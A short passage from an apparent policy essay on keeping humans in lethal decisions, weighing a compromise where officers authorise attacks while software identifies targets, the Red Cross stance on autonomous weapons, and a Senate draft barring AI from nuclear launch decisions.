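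The two sides can often avoid the conflict by giving the person a different decision. In the vehicle example, the officer could decide whether to attack a convoy and how much risk to civilians to accept, while the program tells the vehicles apart. Mistaken attacks would stay at 20 per 1,000 instead of rising to 25, and a person would still make the decision to kill. The Red Cross would probably not be satisfied if the targets were people, since it wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people directly.

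This compromise also becomes harder to defend if machines get better at deciding whether to attack, by a measure that both sides accept. Supporters of human authority would then have to defend it entirely on principle. The decision to launch a nuclear weapon is unlikely to reach that point, because there are almost no real cases to test a machine on. The Senate committee's draft would bar AI from that decision but still allow its use in choosing nuclear targets.
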